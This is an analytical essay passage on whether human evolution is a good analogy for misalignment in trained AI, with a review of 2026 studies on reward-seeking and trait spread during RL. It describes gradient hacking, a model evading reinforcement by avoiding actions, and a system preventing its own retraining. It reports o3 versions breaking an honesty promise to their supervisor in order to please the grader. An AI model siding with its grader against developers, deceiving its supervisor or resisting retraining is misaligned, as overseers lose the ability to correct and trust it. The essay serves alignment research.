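The contraceptive pill became available in 1960, fewer than three generations ago. With generations of 25 years, even an allele with a 1 percent advantage needs about 11,000 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent, so natural selection has had almost no time to adapt human genes to the pill. Human desires are therefore mismatched with reproductive success partly because culture changes much faster than genes do.

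Pope makes this difference in speed central to his criticism. A brain learns within a lifetime far faster than selection changes the genome, and culture let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned. Language models already learn from accumulated human culture, so he sees no reason to expect the same sudden jump in abilities during training. Developers can also collect examples of a new situation and retrain a model within weeks.

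Soares is concerned about a change after which retraining no longer works, for instance because the system has become able to prevent it. How likely such a change is depends on the system's abilities and its developers' precautions. The limit proofs can't help estimate that likelihood, because they describe movement towards better scores on a fixed objective and don't cover behaviour after the objective or the environment has changed.

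### Weak and strong conclusions

The sweetener model is enough to prove, without any evolutionary theory, that a system can score perfectly on an objective without pursuing what its designers meant. Byrnes similarly considers evolution a perfectly good example of how training with a reward need not produce a system whose explicit goal is that reward, but he adds that other examples would work too. The conclusion that a trained system *may* pursue something else therefore holds even if every claimed equivalence between selection and SGD is false.

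Stronger claims, such as that a trained system will *probably* pursue something else or that the problem will get worse with more training, require knowledge of the starting point, the training examples and the systems that training can reach. An expected direction of change doesn't provide this information.

Whether a flaw in an equivalence matters depends on what someone concludes from the equivalence. Selection's average step differs in length from SGD's, which is irrelevant to the claim that a system may learn the wrong goal but matters for a forecast of how soon this will happen. The difference in noise matters for a forecast of which goal the system will learn, as the sweetener model shows.

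Many processes resemble gradient descent, so the resemblance is also weak evidence about what a trained network will be like. Another reply to CuriousApe11, by faul_sname, compares gradient descent with the swimming of *E. coli*. The bacterium alternates between swimming straight and tumbling into a random new direction, and it tumbles less when conditions are good. On average this takes it towards food, roughly along the gradient. This similarity doesn't suggest that a trained network will have a bacterium's goals.

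Evolution is still useful as a rough guide where nothing better is available. It shows that a simple search can produce complicated systems with goals of their own, which is a reason to check for such goals in AI. But once researchers have measured a model's behaviour, those measurements should usually count for more than the analogy.

### Selfish genes and gradient hacking

Gradient hacking is a hypothetical process in which a model, or part of it, influences its own training to preserve itself. It resembles the behaviour of drivers, the alleles that enter more than half of the eggs or sperm. In mice, a group of linked genes called the *t* haplotype harms sperm that do not carry it and protects sperm that do. The harmful and protective genes have to stay together, because a sperm with only the harmful gene would itself be harmed. A reversed stretch of chromosome prevents recombination from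 separating them. Ordinary recombination thus helps to favour alleles that benefit the organism, since most alleles are not reliably inherited with particular others.

The comparison fails for a network's parameters, which leave no copies and so cannot spread as drivers do. Gradient descent with small enough steps on a fixed loss would remove any part of the network that raises the loss, unless that part were at an ordinary local minimum, where every small change to it would raise the loss further.

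In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) describes a "Darwinian" picture in which selection acts on circuits, groups of weights that carry out some computation together. CarolusRenniusVitellius once favoured this picture but now thinks it avoids the hard part, defining a circuit, because its predictions change with the definition. This objection seems right, since biologists can identify an allele and count its copies, while a single weight may take part in many computations at once.

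Reinforcement learning offers a more plausible route, since a model produces the answers from which it learns. If it takes an action with a probability of one in a million, there is only about a 4 percent chance that the action will appear in 40,000 sampled answers. An action that never appears cannot be rewarded, so a model that deliberately avoided some behaviour could keep training from reinforcing it directly. The mathematics of selection does apply here, through the rule that selection cannot favour an absent type, but the types are answers rather than parts of the network.

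### Reward-seeking in language models

Direct evidence about what training produces became available in 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Good behaviour in training cannot reveal this, because as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader acts the same way as one that follows the developers. The two motives are like sweetness and nourishment in the earlier example.

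To separate them, the team trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The team then compared how the two copies behaved on the same task. The team trained the beliefs into the weights because a model that reads such a statement in a prompt may disbelieve it or recognize a test.

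The team applied this method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish the work only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
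|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A wider test used 14 coding evaluations and harmless style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks. On average, the model sided with the grader against users or developers more often as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the conflict in the documents was between two authorities other than the grader, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that the trend arose only because later versions had absorbed the documents better.

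Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 points in a version that others had trained to cheat on tests.

These results support the conclusion that training can produce a system that works against its developers' wishes, but they do not fit the human precedent well. Humans mostly do not care about their genetic fitness, whereas late versions of o3 pursued something very close to their training signal more than early versions did. The closest biological counterpart would be people who had evolved a desire to maximize their number of descendants. Someone forecasting from human evolution would have expected the opposite failure. Proponents of the risk argument can fairly reply that both failures are dangerous, but if the analogy would fit either outcome, this one does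 not count as a successful prediction.

The usual remedy for a wrong goal is to add training examples in which it gives a different result from the right goal, as with the sweeteners. Højmark and colleagues explain why this may fail against reward-seeking. Whenever the grader and the developers disagree, training rewards the answer the grader scores higher. More examples therefore help only if the grader is right, and even then a model that correctly predicts how the grader will score its answers gets full reward.

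The finding may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. Both o3 and Olmo 3 went through gradient-based reinforcement learning, so a theorem about gradient steps in general cannot explain why one became more reward-seeking and the other did not. The explanation has to come from details such as the tasks, the graders, the amount of training or the models' abilities.

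### Why traits spread during training

Two further papers examine how a trait can become more common when it is not explicitly rewarded. Soubki and colleagues treat each prompt-answer pair as a member of a population. Let $s$ be 1 if the answer has the trait and 0 if not, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which a training step multiplies the answer's probability. Training does not change whether a given answer has the trait, so the transmission term of the Price equation is zero, and the change in the trait's frequency is exactly $\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)$. If 30 percent of answers have the trait and a step makes each of them 1.1 times as probable, the trait's frequency rises to 33 percent.

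They tested this on Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a small language model, with multiple-choice arithmetic problems. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestions were right between 10 and 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. They then measured how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the prompt suggested it than when the prompt suggested a different wrong answer. After 100 training steps, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion.

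The estimates from the Price equation closely matched the measured changes. This confirms that the team could estimate the covariance from a limited sample of answers. Because calculating $\omega$ requires the model's probabilities after the step as well as before it, the match does not show that the equation can forecast what a training run will do.

Soubki and colleagues call the spread of such traits "hitchhiking", but the term covers two different cases. In genetics, a hitchhiking allele has no effect of its own and spreads because of its neighbours. Following a suggestion that is right half the time does improve accuracy, since random guessing among four options is right only a quarter of the time. The paper's biological example has the same problem. It presents the male widowbird's long tail as a trait that accompanies fitness without causing it, but in the experiment it cites, males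 with artificially lengthened tails had more mating success. Lande and Arnold's regression separates direct selection on a trait from selection on correlated traits, which a covariance alone cannot do.

The distinction affects what developers should do. If following suggestions earns reward directly, they can make the suggestions less reliable in training. If a trait only happens to accompany good answers, they can add good answers that lack the trait.

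Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more or less common. It is meant to let researchers test arguments about these pressures that have so far been mostly qualitative. For example, Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to increase reward-seeking, because following the grader's preferences scores well in many environments. To see why this is plausible, suppose each successful use multiplies a strategy's odds by 1.01, and training consists of 1,000 tasks. The odds of a trick that works in only one environment, which supplies 100 of the tasks, grow by a factor of 2.7, while the odds of a strategy that works everywhere grow by a factor of about 21,000.

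Trait spread follows the same mathematics as selection in one respect. If a trait belongs to the answer itself, its frequency can change only if the answers' probabilities change. Because of how the change is counted, any exact account of it must then agree with the covariance in the Price equation, as it would for bacteria.

A model's answers share parameters, so they are not independent types. In the update that *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* derives, rewards for answers to one prompt also affect answers to other prompts. Reward on coding tasks can therefore make a trait more common in conversations that no grader scored. The Price equation does not specify how strongly the parameters link the two kinds of answer, so researchers have to measure this to predict whether the trait will become more common.
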